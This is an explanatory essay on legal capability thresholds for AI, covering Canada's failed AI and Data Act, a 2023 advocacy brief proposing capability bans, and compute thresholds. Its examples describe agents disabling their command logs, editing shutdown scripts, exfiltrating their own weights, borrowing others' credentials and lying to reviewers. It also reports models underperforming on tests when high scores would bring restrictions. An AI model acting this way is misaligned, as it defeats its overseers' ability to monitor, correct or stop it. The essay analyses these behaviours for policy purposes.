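# Banning AI systems that can evade monitoring or refuse shutdown: capability thresholds in Canadian and EU-style law

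## What a legal capability threshold has to specify

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a legal duty or a ban begins. Technology laws more often regulate what people do with a product or the harm it causes. Some proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) would ban systems for what they can do, such as copying themselves to another computer or preventing their operators from switching them off, whatever their purpose. The fullest Canadian proposal of this kind is a 2023 brief. The European Union's AI Act instead bans a list of practices and puts the most capable general models in a class with extra safety duties.

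The question became practical in 2025, when a California statute, an EU code of practice and a US Senate bill all addressed loss of control, according to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Apollo Research. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In June 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two named models, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted the restrictions within the month, after a Commerce Department review. That summer OpenAI, a rival developer, paused training for two weeks after a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his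 approach to regulation* (2026).

### The behaviours at issue

The proposals mostly concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a command line or a web browser. A model can be copied because it is a set of files containing its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the code that runs them. Six behaviours recur in the legal texts and the experiments.

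- Evading monitoring: acting so that the people or tools watching a system do not see what it does. An agent turns off the log of its commands before it runs one that its instructions forbid.
- Self-replication: making working copies of itself, in particular on machines its owner does not control. An agent rents a server, installs its own files there and starts a second instance.
- Self-exfiltration: copying its own weights and code out of its owner's control. A model running in a company's data centre uploads its weights to an outside storage account.
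- Spawning other systems: creating, training or launching further AI systems without human approval. A coding agent trains a small model to take over part of its job and leaves it running.
- Autonomous resource acquisition: gaining money, computing power or access that nobody told it to obtain. An agent that has used up its computing budget finds a colleague's password in a file and carries on under that account.
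- Shutdown resistance: acting to prevent or delay a shutdown. An agent reads that a script will end its process in ten minutes, and edits the script.

Self-replication and self-exfiltration overlap but are different. A model can replicate without exfiltrating anything if its developer has already published the weights. A model that uploads its own weights elsewhere has exfiltrated them, but it has not replicated until the copy is running.

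The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with advisers from over 30 countries, lists oversight evasion and autonomous replication among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. It describes the first as behaviours that circumvent or disable monitoring, and the second as an ability to create or maintain copies. This mix of behaviours and abilities is harmless in a scientific survey but would decide cases under a statute, because a ban worded around an ability covers systems that have never exercised it. Both definitions rest on observable outputs and their effects, which a drafter would want because a court could then apply them without finding that a machine intended anything.

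Loss of control itself would be a poor trigger for a ban. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and by then a ban would be too late. The Senate bill, as Stix and colleagues quote it, includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". The bill uses that wording to describe what a government department should evaluate. Read literally, a ban triggered by the same wording would cover a shop's chatbot that starts giving tax advice.

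### Capability, propensity, use and event

A law can apply to a capability, meaning what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it to do its best. It can apply to a propensity, meaning how often the system does something without being told to in given conditions. Or it can disregard the system's own properties and apply to a use, meaning what a person does with the system, or to an event that has happened.

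Measurements suggest that capability and propensity should be kept separate, though people often conflate them. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests whose domains include self-proliferation, compared models' propensity scores with their ratings on LMArena, a public ranking of general language ability, and found the two largely unrelated. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, had a very high rating but a much lower propensity than most of the models ranked above it. Propensity is also currently harder to measure. Capability testing has a formal model that compares a system's ability with a task's difficulty. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that most propensity indicators merely aggregate a bias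 or tendency because propensity testing has no equivalent, and proposes one.

For example, a law on capability covers an agent once a tester tells it to copy its files to a rented server and the copy runs. The law applies even if the agent has never made such a copy unasked.

A law based on propensity probably would not cover the agent, but the claim that it "never" copies itself has to be expressed as a rate. Suppose testers give it 1,000 opportunities to copy itself and it takes none. The usual statistical bound (three divided by the number of trials, at 95 per cent confidence) still allows a true rate of up to 0.3 per cent, and at that rate a million comparable opportunities would yield about 3,000 copies. The bound holds only for conditions like those in the trials. A drafter who chooses propensity therefore has to specify a rate, a number of trials and a set of conditions.

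Under a law on use, compliance depends on how the operator uses the agent. A firm may comply if it has the agent sort invoices on a machine with no outside connection, but may break the law if it gives the same agent a cloud account and a payment card. A law on events applies only once a copy is running somewhere, and can then impose a duty to report or liability for damage. The drafter still has to decide whether a copy counts if a user asked for it.

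Bengio and colleagues treat ability, propensity and an enabling deployment environment as jointly necessary for loss of control. That looks like an argument against banning ability alone, since such a ban also prohibits systems that lack the other two. Stix and colleagues advise policymakers to work on where a system is deployed, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do, because the role of capabilities and propensities is still poorly understood. A defender of capability bans can answer that permissions are the easiest of these to change. A customer can widen them in a minute, long after any regulator has reviewed the system, whereas the ability stays with the model's weights wherever they are copied.

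### The parts of a prohibition

"No one shall make an AI that can copy itself" sounds complete, and leaves at least eight matters open.

| Part | What the drafter has to settle | In a ban on self-replication |
|---|---|---|
| Object covered | The model alone, or the system built around it | Weights on a disk, or weights plus tools and a cloud account |
| Triggering ability | Which act, and at what level of success | One copy in ten tries on an open server, or reliable copying past identity checks |
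| Proof | Who tests, how hard they try, who bears the burden | A regulator's own test, or the developer's declaration |
| Conduct forbidden | Training, possessing, selling or using | A ban on sale alone leaves the system in the laboratory |
| Mental element | Knowledge, recklessness, or no fault at all | A developer that never tested for copying |
| Exceptions | Which people or purposes the ban spares | Safety researchers who study copying in a sealed network |
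| Penalty | Fines, prison, withdrawal or deletion | Deletion achieves little if a copy has already left |
| Amendment | Who may change the list, and how quickly | Parliament by statute, or a minister by regulation |

A legal threshold has to specify whether it applies to models or to systems. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything beyond them, such as calls to other software, but they note that no common distinction exists. Weights stored on a disk cannot copy anything by themselves, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that an agent's capability lies in its scaffolding, the surrounding loop of tools and memory, as much as in the model. If that is right, whether a model is banned could depend on scaffolding that its developer has never seen, while a ban on systems would leave the developer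 free to sell the model that supplies much of the capability.

The ability that triggers the ban is also hard to define narrowly. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, observe that a system that can write better code might also write code to replicate itself. Copying files, renting a server and starting a program are routine software administration, so a trigger made up of those steps would cover any competent coding agent. The drafter could narrow it by requiring that the system get past a safeguard or complete the whole sequence without human help, but a developer could dispute whether its system met either condition.

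Proof depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A weak test can clear a dangerous system. The model's behaviour can also distort the result. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models scored lower on capability tests when told that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. A statutory threshold attaches the same kind of consequence to high scores. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, makes these lowered scores harder to rule out.

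If the offence's mental element is knowledge, an honest developer surprised by a new ability is not liable, but developers also have an incentive not to look for such abilities. To counter that incentive, drafters can pair the ban with a duty to test, or punish recklessness as well as knowledge.

### Training compute as a stand-in

A capability test can be run only after the developer has paid for training and the weights exist. Lawmakers have looked for a quantity they can know earlier, and most have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 processor performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 such chips one week, or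 5,300 chips ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes this hardware-based count and a second method that starts from the model's size. A common rule of thumb for the second method is six operations per parameter (one number in the weights) for every token, or word fragment, of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under 10^25.

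A training-compute threshold is attractive largely because it is easy to administer. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, a regularity known as scaling laws. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts small firms. The EU presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations. An American executive order, which Ansari lists as revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26.

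*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk, and concludes that compute thresholds should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler would use compute thresholds only as an initial filter to select models for closer testing. A risk threshold instead specifies a level of harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft proposal from Anthropic that sets this level at over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

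Even as a filter, a fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). At those rates, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about seven months to two years. Developers can also use more compute when the model is answering. Ansari suggests that repeated sampling and longer reasoning may let a model trained on 10^24 operations reach a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations.

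In December 2026, for example, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He added that reliance on the 10^26 line had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has proposed a line of 10^25 since June. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that such a line could impose costs on smaller developers and so favour richer laboratories, according to *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026). The objection has some force, because two of a compute threshold's original attractions now conflict. The line has to fall to keep up with ability but stay high to spare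 small firms.

Other early measurements also have gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this figure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Many of the skills an agent would need to copy itself are of this kind.

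### Risk tiers

A risk tier is a class of systems with its own set of legal duties, which get stricter as the risk rises. In the lowest tier, a law may require nothing, or only that a chatbot disclose that it is a machine. Higher tiers require testing, documentation and incident reports, and the law bans systems in the top tier, unacceptable risk. Legislators have to decide which tier an ability such as shutdown resistance belongs in. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) applies a similar division to compute limits in proposed international agreements. A "strict" threshold prohibits the activity above it, while a "regulated" one requires a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight proposals it compares give numbers, and their strict limits on training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. One of the four would prohibit training above 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic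 risk and adds duties.

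## Canada's AI and Data Act and the law since its failure

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act is the only general AI law that the Canadian government has put before Parliament. It was Part 3 of Bill C-27, which was introduced in June 2022 and would also have rewritten federal privacy law. The bill died in January 2025, and nothing comparable has replaced it. AI Governance and Safety Canada, an advocacy group, wrote its 2023 brief on capability bans in response to the bill.

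### The bill of 2022

The main part of the Act dealt with "high-impact" systems but left open which systems those were. Section 5 of the Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3* (2022) defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria in regulations, which the federal cabinet would write later. Anyone who designed, developed, offered or operated an AI system in the course of interprovincial or international trade had to assess whether it was high-impact. If it was, they had to identify and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, check that their measures worked, and notify the minister if use of the system caused or was likely to cause material harm. Anyone who offered or operated such a system also had to publish a plain-language description of it. Most of these duties applied "in accordance with the regulations", so a developer reading the bill in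 2022 could not tell how much mitigation would be enough.

The Act defined harm narrowly, as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. The penalty sections distinguished an individual from "a person who is not an individual", such as a company, so damage to a company apparently did not count. If an agent installed itself on a firm's servers and ran up the firm's cloud bill, that would not have been harm under the Act unless an individual was also harmed.

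Section 17 let the minister order a person responsible for a high-impact system to stop using it or stop making it available, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that its use gave rise to "a serious risk of imminent harm". That test fits self-replication poorly, because an evaluator who watches an agent copy itself in a sealed network has learned what it could do given an opening, and that opening may be months away or never come. The section also did not mention training a system or keeping its weights. Under a separate power, the minister could order corrective measures after an audit, but could require an audit only on reasonable grounds to believe that someone had already breached a duty or an order to hand over records.

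A company that breached the duties would have faced a fine of up to $10 million (Canadian) or 3 per cent of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater, unless it could show due diligence. Defying a stop order was not one of the listed offences. Instead, the minister could have filed the order in the Federal Court, making it enforceable as a court order.

The Act's general offence, in section 39, applied to any AI system, high-impact or not. A prosecutor had to prove that a person

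1. made the system available for use, without lawful excuse;
2. knew that someone was likely to suffer serious harm from its use, whether bodily or mental, or substantial damage to their property, or was reckless about this;
3. and that the use did cause such harm or damage.

A second branch covered people who released a system with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss. Companies could have been fined up to $25 million or 5 per cent of gross global revenue, whichever was greater, so a firm with revenue of $2 billion could have been fined up to $100 million. An individual could have been imprisoned for up to five years less a day.

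This is a law on events, as the previous section used the term, because no offence exists until someone has been hurt. The mental element narrows it further, since recklessness in Canadian criminal law means seeing a risk and going ahead anyway. A developer that never tested its agent for self-replication may not have seen the risk, although a written warning from its own staff would make that hard to argue.

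### The amendments of November 2023

The House of Commons passed the bill at second reading on 24 April 2023, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), and sent it to its industry committee. Witnesses and MPs asked above all for clarity. On 28 November François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, sent the committee amendments and an explanatory guide, both prepared by his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023).

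The amendments replaced the unwritten criteria for "high-impact" with a schedule of seven classes of use:

- decisions about employment, from recruitment to dismissal;
- decisions about who gets a service, at what price and in what order;
- biometric identification, and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind;
- moderation and ranking of content on online platforms;
- health care and emergency services;
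- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them;
- police work.

A system was high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within a class, regardless of what the system was able to do. A simple scoring formula that ranked job applicants would qualify if it counted as AI. An agent that could rent a server and install itself there would not qualify, as long as its developer intended it for writing software.

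Such an agent would more likely have fallen under a new set of duties for general-purpose systems, which are designed for use in many fields, including some not considered during development. Before first release, the supplier would have had to assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use, and establish and test measures against them. It would also have had to build in any human oversight features the regulations required and obtain an outside assessment of its compliance. Firms operating the system would then have had to keep it under human oversight.

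The amendments' rule on ceasing operations came closest to addressing loss of control. An operator with reasonable grounds to suspect that a system had caused serious harm, or that the safeguards against serious harm were not working, would have had to investigate. If the suspicion proved right, the operator would have had to shut the system down until better safeguards were in place and report to a new AI and Data Commissioner. The department's guide extends this to "near misses", in which luck or outside intervention prevented the harm. An agent that switched off its own activity log might well have triggered the duty, because a log the agent can disable is a failed safeguard. But the operator would have had to notice the failure, and it would have relied on that log to do so.

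The minister's powers grew as well. Stop orders would now apply to general-purpose systems, on grounds of "imminent and serious harm". The minister could also permanently end a system's operation, in effect banning that system, if no fix could bring its supplier or operator into compliance. The Commissioner could test a system directly during an audit, which the 2022 text had not provided for.

The 2022 bill regulated the design and development of AI systems in the course of trade, but a proposed amendment would have narrowed this scope. The merged text in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), prepared for a law firm, has a new section 5.1 that limits the main part of the Act to systems and models made available in trade and to the operation of systems in use in trade. According to the department's guide, developers would not have to demonstrate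 compliance before putting a system on the market, "such as during research and development". The department gave alignment with the EU's AI Act as a reason for the change.

### A self-copying agent in the laboratory

Suppose a Canadian company discovers during testing that its unreleased agent can copy its weights to a rented server and start a second instance there. The agent is a general-purpose system, and none of its intended uses falls within the seven classes.

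| Where the agent is | Under the 2022 bill | With the 2023 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| In testing | Duty to assess and reduce risks, if cabinet's criteria covered it | No duties |
| At work inside the company | The same | Arguably the operator's duties |
| On sale | The same, plus the general offence if someone comes to serious harm | General-purpose duties, plus the general offence |
| Escaped, never released | Possibly a duty to notify the minister of material harm, if the criteria covered it | Probably nothing |

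None of the provisions in the table is a ban. Under the 2022 wording, cabinet could have set a capability threshold, because it could have chosen any criteria for "high-impact", including an ability to self-replicate. A company whose agent met that threshold would have had to manage the risk and keep records, but it could have continued developing the agent.

The entry for internal use is uncertain. Section 5.1 covered the operation of systems "used in the course of" trade, which might include a company's use of its unreleased agent to work on commercial software. The phrase "put into use" in the department's guide supports this reading. An agent under test in a sealed network would fit neither phrase.

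Another gap concerns systems that escape, because the general offence requires that a person make the system available for use. If an agent copies itself out of the laboratory, a court would have to read those words very broadly to find that its developer made it available. None of the 2023 amendments changed this offence.

Regulating AI systems only once they reach the market assumes that a system stays in the laboratory until someone decides to release it, which is unsafe to assume of a system capable of self-exfiltration. There is a case for this limit, because a model in a sealed network has hurt nobody and rules on development also apply to universities and hobbyists.

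### Who should write the list

The most persistent objection to the Act, a loosely constitutional one, was that Parliament would pass a framework and the government would later decide what it meant. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer who testified before the committee, argued that the amendments didn't fix this problem. In his view, the seven classes were so broad that nobody could tell from them what the government meant to regulate. The bill still left the key obligations to regulations and contained no principles to guide whoever wrote them. Cabinet had to consider certain factors before adding a class of use, such as the severity of the possible harm, but it could add a class even if every factor weighed against doing so. The Commissioner would remain an official of the industry department.

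The department answered that AI changes too fast for a fixed list. A new section 36.1 would have let cabinet add, change or delete classes by regulation, as the government already could under the Transportation of Dangerous Goods Act. The bill's history supports the department. The 2022 text had no rules for general-purpose systems. ChatGPT appeared five months after the bill's introduction, and the minister proposed rules for such systems a year after that. The government would presumably have moved faster if it could have updated a schedule by regulation.

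This flexibility did not extend to capability thresholds, because section 36.1 allowed cabinet to add only "a class or subclass of uses". Cabinet could have added the use of AI in power stations, but an ability such as shutdown resistance is not a use, and listing it would have needed an amendment by Parliament. By contrast, the dangerous goods statute used as a comparison classifies substances by their properties, so petrol is a flammable liquid whatever its owner plans to do with it.

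Cabinet could also have required a test for self-replication through regulations, because the Act would have required suppliers of general-purpose systems to take "all measures prescribed by regulation" before release. Sookman's objection would then fully apply, because an unelected drafter would be choosing the test and the pass mark. It would apply even more strongly to a ban, which would leave a firm with no product to sell, whereas a firm that disagrees with a duty to test can run the test and complain afterwards.

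Sookman also criticized the Act for regulating too much, the opposite of the complaint from advocates of capability bans. He argued that because the amendments defined general-purpose systems by the breadth of their design, they would cover many that pose little or no risk. He also warned that new rules on machine learning models would burden researchers and open-source developers. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would address part of this complaint, since most general-purpose systems would fall below it.

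### The bill's end and the bills of 2026

Champagne warned in his letter that without the Act, AI systems would "remain unregulated in Canada for many more years". The committee had not finished with the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued. The bill died because prorogation ends the session and any government bills that have not passed.

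The privacy half of the package has since returned as Bill C-36. The Parliament of Canada's record shows the bill at second reading in the Commons, and its long title refers to privacy and consumer data but not to an AI act. In June 2026, the Senate of Canada's social affairs committee found in an interim report that Canada had no comprehensive legal framework for AI in force.

The government's main response to AI harms is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which it introduced on 10 June 2026. Its centrepiece, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), is a temporary ban on social media accounts for people under 16. The bill would also require chatbot services to intervene when a user is in crisis and forbid chatbots to pose as humans. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* raises the concern that chatbots sometimes reinforce harmful behaviour or respond unsafely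 in sensitive situations. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules. Administrative penalties could reach $10 million or 3 per cent of gross global revenue, and fines for offences could reach $20 million or 5 per cent, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*.

These duties cover what a chatbot tells its users and what it lets them believe about it, regardless of whether the underlying model can copy itself or resist shutdown. A coding agent that takes instructions in plain English might count as a chatbot service, and its operator would then have to give its users a crisis protocol and an honest label. McCarthy Tétrault, another law firm, notes that future regulations will define key elements of the scheme, much as in 2022. Regulations could extend the bill to other online services, but only those that pose risks to children, so this power is poorly suited to addressing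 loss of control. The Senate committee also reads the bill as specific to chatbots and "not intended to regulate AI technologies more generally".

### Loss of control in the debate of 2026

The Senate committee heard from 29 witnesses between February and May 2026, before it wrote its report. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the researchers behind modern machine learning, and the founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada. Hinton told senators that machines more intelligent than people would pose a long-term existential threat, and added, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control." The committee recorded similar warnings from many experts and listed emergency planning for superintelligence as a topic for later study. Its glossary defines superintelligence as a hypothetical peak of AI ability, beyond overall human intelligence.

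The senators' recommendation on AI law is otherwise fairly strong. They want a comprehensive framework "urgently", with an independent regulator and rigorous testing before deployment. They would base it on the precautionary principle, which in Canadian usage means that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone decisions when there is a risk of serious or irreversible harm. An advocate of capability bans could cite that principle, because the evidence on self-replicating agents is incomplete and an escaped copy may be impossible to recall. But the committee applies the principle to risk-based testing, and a duty to test before deployment leaves work inside the laboratory largely unregulated, as the 2023 amendments did. The report mentions the EU's AI Act and California's laws as possible models but does not recommend prohibiting any class of system.

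In June 2026 a group of MPs and senators went further and campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would set a capability threshold, but one far above the behaviours at issue in the 2023 brief. If it used the Senate committee's definition, an agent could copy files to a rented server and edit a shutdown script and still be legal, because neither takes superhuman intelligence. A ban on self-replication could apply to a system with fairly modest capabilities.

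Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence, has emphasized institutions more than prohibitions. In early September, a researcher left Anthropic and said that people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all". Solomon replied that solutions existed (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*, 2026). A week later he promised a technology "super-regulator" "with teeth" (Nichols, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*, 2026). He apparently meant the Digital Safety Commission, which would have enforcement powers over chatbots and social media as Bill C-34 stands. The Senate committee would like a single national regulator of this kind to oversee the rest of AI governance too, which would require further legislation.

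The government has taken up the larger risks with other countries. On 22 September, Solomon said he had spoken with his G7 counterparts about an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). Prime Minister Mark Carney had recently raised the subject with other leaders, and Solomon described Canada as "advocating alongside our partners" (The Canadian Press, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). Starting with international talks is reasonable for a country that imports most of its frontier models. A domestic ban could keep a dangerous system off the Canadian market, but it could not prevent a laboratory in California from building one, and a copy that escaped from that laboratory could still reach Canadian servers.

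By November, Solomon was calling safety the government's "number one priority" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). He named the safety of children and adults, privacy and data. Apart from safety in general, those are the subjects of the two bills already before Parliament.

MPs have so many AI studies under way that a proposal for a permanent House committee on AI has support across parties, according to *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* (Legree, 2026). The Senate committee's final report is due by 31 December 2026.

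## The 2023 Canadian proposal to ban systems by capability

AI Governance and Safety Canada sent its brief to the House of Commons industry committee on 3 November 2023, about three weeks before the minister's amendments. Tessari L'Allié (2023), the group's founder, asked for a thorough rewrite of the AI and Data Act. He thought existing laws failed above all on general-purpose systems, whose capabilities he called "unpredictable and sometimes unacceptable". (Quotations from the brief are translations of its French version, which seems to be a translation itself: it once renders the English "deception" as *déception*, French for disappointment.)

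The brief presents policy recommendations in two columns, with rules on the left and reasons on the right. According to AIGS Canada's *AIGS submits comprehensive Bill C-27 recommendations*, exact wording for the bill would follow once the minister's text was public. The layout affects the scope of the proposed ban because several important limits appear only in the right column.

### Four tiers

Tessari L'Allié wanted four risk tiers in place of the Act's single class of high-impact systems.

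| Tier | What puts a system there | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Abilities such as designing weapons of mass destruction; more than 10^25 training operations | A moratorium |
| High-risk general-purpose | Passing for a human, helping with crimes, high scores on standard tests; more than 10^24 training operations | A licence, audits, incident reports, security standards, public consultation before release |
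| High-risk single-purpose | A narrow use, such as hiring, that no sector's own law covers | The Act's duties for high-impact systems |
| Moderate or low risk | Everything else, such as Netflix recommendations | Nothing by default |

The top tier is for systems with abilities "for which no reliable method of mitigating the risks currently exists". Whether a system belongs there therefore depends partly on the state of safety research, and the system could move down a tier once someone finds a reliable method.

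A licence for the general-purpose tier would have required only a simple online form, but anyone who illegally distributed the source code or weights of a model in this tier would have faced criminal charges. The tier's compute threshold of 10^24 operations would have covered models about as large as ChatGPT 3.5. Tessari L'Allié also suggested treating a score of 70 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, as a sign of high risk, though he would have left the choice of tests to regulators.

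### The weapons clauses

The definition of an unacceptable-risk system covers complete AI systems and models that can power one. It begins with weapons, and one clause bans systems that can design weapons of mass destruction or otherwise provide the means to make them. Tessari L'Allié noted that AI in 2023 could already give advice on simple explosives, so he presumably had a higher level of ability in mind, but the clause does not specify how much help a system must be able to give before it is banned.

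Another clause would ban systems that autonomously direct lethal weapons, unless the Minister of National Defence controls them. It would stop civilian development and leave military use to arms-control treaties and other laws. No other clause in the list makes an exception for a particular owner.

### The clauses on control

The remaining five clauses deal with loss of control. The clause on self-modification concerns systems that reorganise themselves to gain new abilities after a user gives them an ordinary goal. In Tessari L'Allié's example, someone asks a system to find a cure for a disease, and it first edits its own weights to become far more intelligent. He objected that nobody plans or foresees the new abilities, and that the original safety mechanisms may fail as the system changes. Some developers now share this worry. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December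 2026 that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

The clause goes further than Kaplan's formula because it makes no allowance for oversight. It also covers systems that enable the repeated improvement of another system, and the brief's examples include scaffolding and optimisers. Read literally, the clause covers a program that tunes a model for recognising diseased wheat by trying hundreds of settings and keeping the best one.

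The clause on copying says little more than "self-exfiltration" and "self-replication", and the terms are explained in the reasons column. A system exfiltrates itself if it copies its weights and code to servers outside the model owner's control in order to pursue some unrelated goal. Self-replication is the ability to make copies, potentially millions, on machines outside the owner's control. The obvious target is an agent that rents a server and starts a second instance there.

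The word "owner" is a problem for models with published weights. A developer that releases its weights arguably still owns the model but does not control its users' computers. If a dental practice asks an assistant built on such a model to install itself on a receptionist's laptop, the assistant replicates on a machine outside the developer's control. The condition about an unrelated goal might exempt the assistant, but the brief states that condition only for exfiltration.

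Autonomous resource acquisition covers systems able to acquire, illegally possess, increase or control resources such as money and computing power without explicit instruction from the user or owner. Tessari L'Allié later gave MPs the example of an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that had devised a way to mine cryptocurrency for itself while it had an unrelated goal. The definition might also cover harmless systems, such as an automated pension manager that reinvests dividends without the client approving each trade. The pension manager falls outside the definition only if one general instruction at sign-up counts as explicit. On that reading, an agent whose user told it to finish a job "whatever it takes" could also have explicit instructions.

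The brief divides deception into two kinds. Passive deception means giving a user false information unintentionally, and it puts a general-purpose system in the second tier. Active deception means that a system can pursue its goal by lying to people or manipulating them into acts or omissions that harm themselves or society. An agent would clearly qualify if it assured its reviewer that a log was complete to keep the reviewer from looking. A poker program could also qualify, because it bluffs people into folding winning hands, which costs them money. Nearly any capable chatbot can lie if instructed to, so the clause may cover a good share of the models already in use.

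The shutdown clause covers systems able to "avoid or prevent" attempts to stop them. Tessari L'Allié's theoretical reason for it is that any system with a goal has an incentive to avoid whatever would keep it from reaching that goal. He expected badly designed advanced systems to recognise their situation and actively block users or the police. An agent that edits its own shutdown script would fall under the clause. So might a hospital's AI patient monitor that switches to battery power when unplugged and asks a nurse to confirm before it turns off. For this clause, even the reasons column has no exception for a system that resists shutdown because its makers designed it to.

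Most of these explanations mix capability with propensity. The word "able" suggests capability, but phrases such as "without explicit instruction" describe what a system does unprompted. To show that an agent can copy itself unprompted, a tester has to give it some other task and wait to see whether it does. The developer could never prove through such tests that the agent lacks this ability, though a single unprompted copy in 10,000 runs would be enough to prove that it has it.

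### The line at 10^25 operations

The next criterion covers any system that took more than 10^25 operations to train and develop, or that is built on a model above that figure, regardless of its observed abilities. Tessari L'Allié set the threshold there because nobody can reliably predict what larger systems will be able to do. He also believed that it roughly matched the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and would affect only larger training runs.

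The proposed compute threshold was meant to start above GPT-4, but it was probably too low. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, took 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and describes the model as similar to GPT-4 in training compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model at this scale and counts more than 30 since. If these estimates are right, the threshold would have covered GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight months before the brief.

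Building on a large model counts as well, because further training keeps the original's abilities and adds to them. A student who adjusted Llama 3.1 405B, a large downloadable model from Meta, for an afternoon would then have a system above the threshold. Epoch AI does not count such variants as separate models, and expected the EU not to regulate them unless they significantly changed the risk. The brief's logic is sound with respect to danger, since an adjusted copy of a dangerous model is about as dangerous as the original. The drawback is that the number of banned systems grows whenever a hobbyist adjusts one.

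Tessari L'Allié thought that the American executive order's higher threshold of 10^26 would be irrelevant by the time the Canadian Act took effect. That prediction has held up well, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below that threshold. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Kaplan's statement that many of them used "considerably less" and adds that the figures include reinforcement learning.

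He expected regulators to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 216, so a threshold of 10^25 operations in November 2023 would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^22 by November 2026 to cover the same abilities. Many universities could perform that many operations, which would take about 240 of Nvidia's A100 processors a week at full speed, or 24 of them ten weeks.

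Under the brief's forecast, the compute clause will become irrelevant once an average personal computer can train an unacceptable-risk system. A single A100 performs about 10^22 operations in a year. That would be enough to match the brief's original compute threshold by autumn 2027 at sixfold annual progress, or by early 2030 at threefold progress, the low end of published estimates.

Epoch AI drew the opposite lesson from similar trends, namely that regulators must either raise compute thresholds over time or deal with a large number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A regulator that wants to examine only the few most advanced models should raise the threshold, but one that wants to ban a fixed set of capabilities has to lower it and accept that the ban will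 affect more people every year.

### Any one criterion, or all of them

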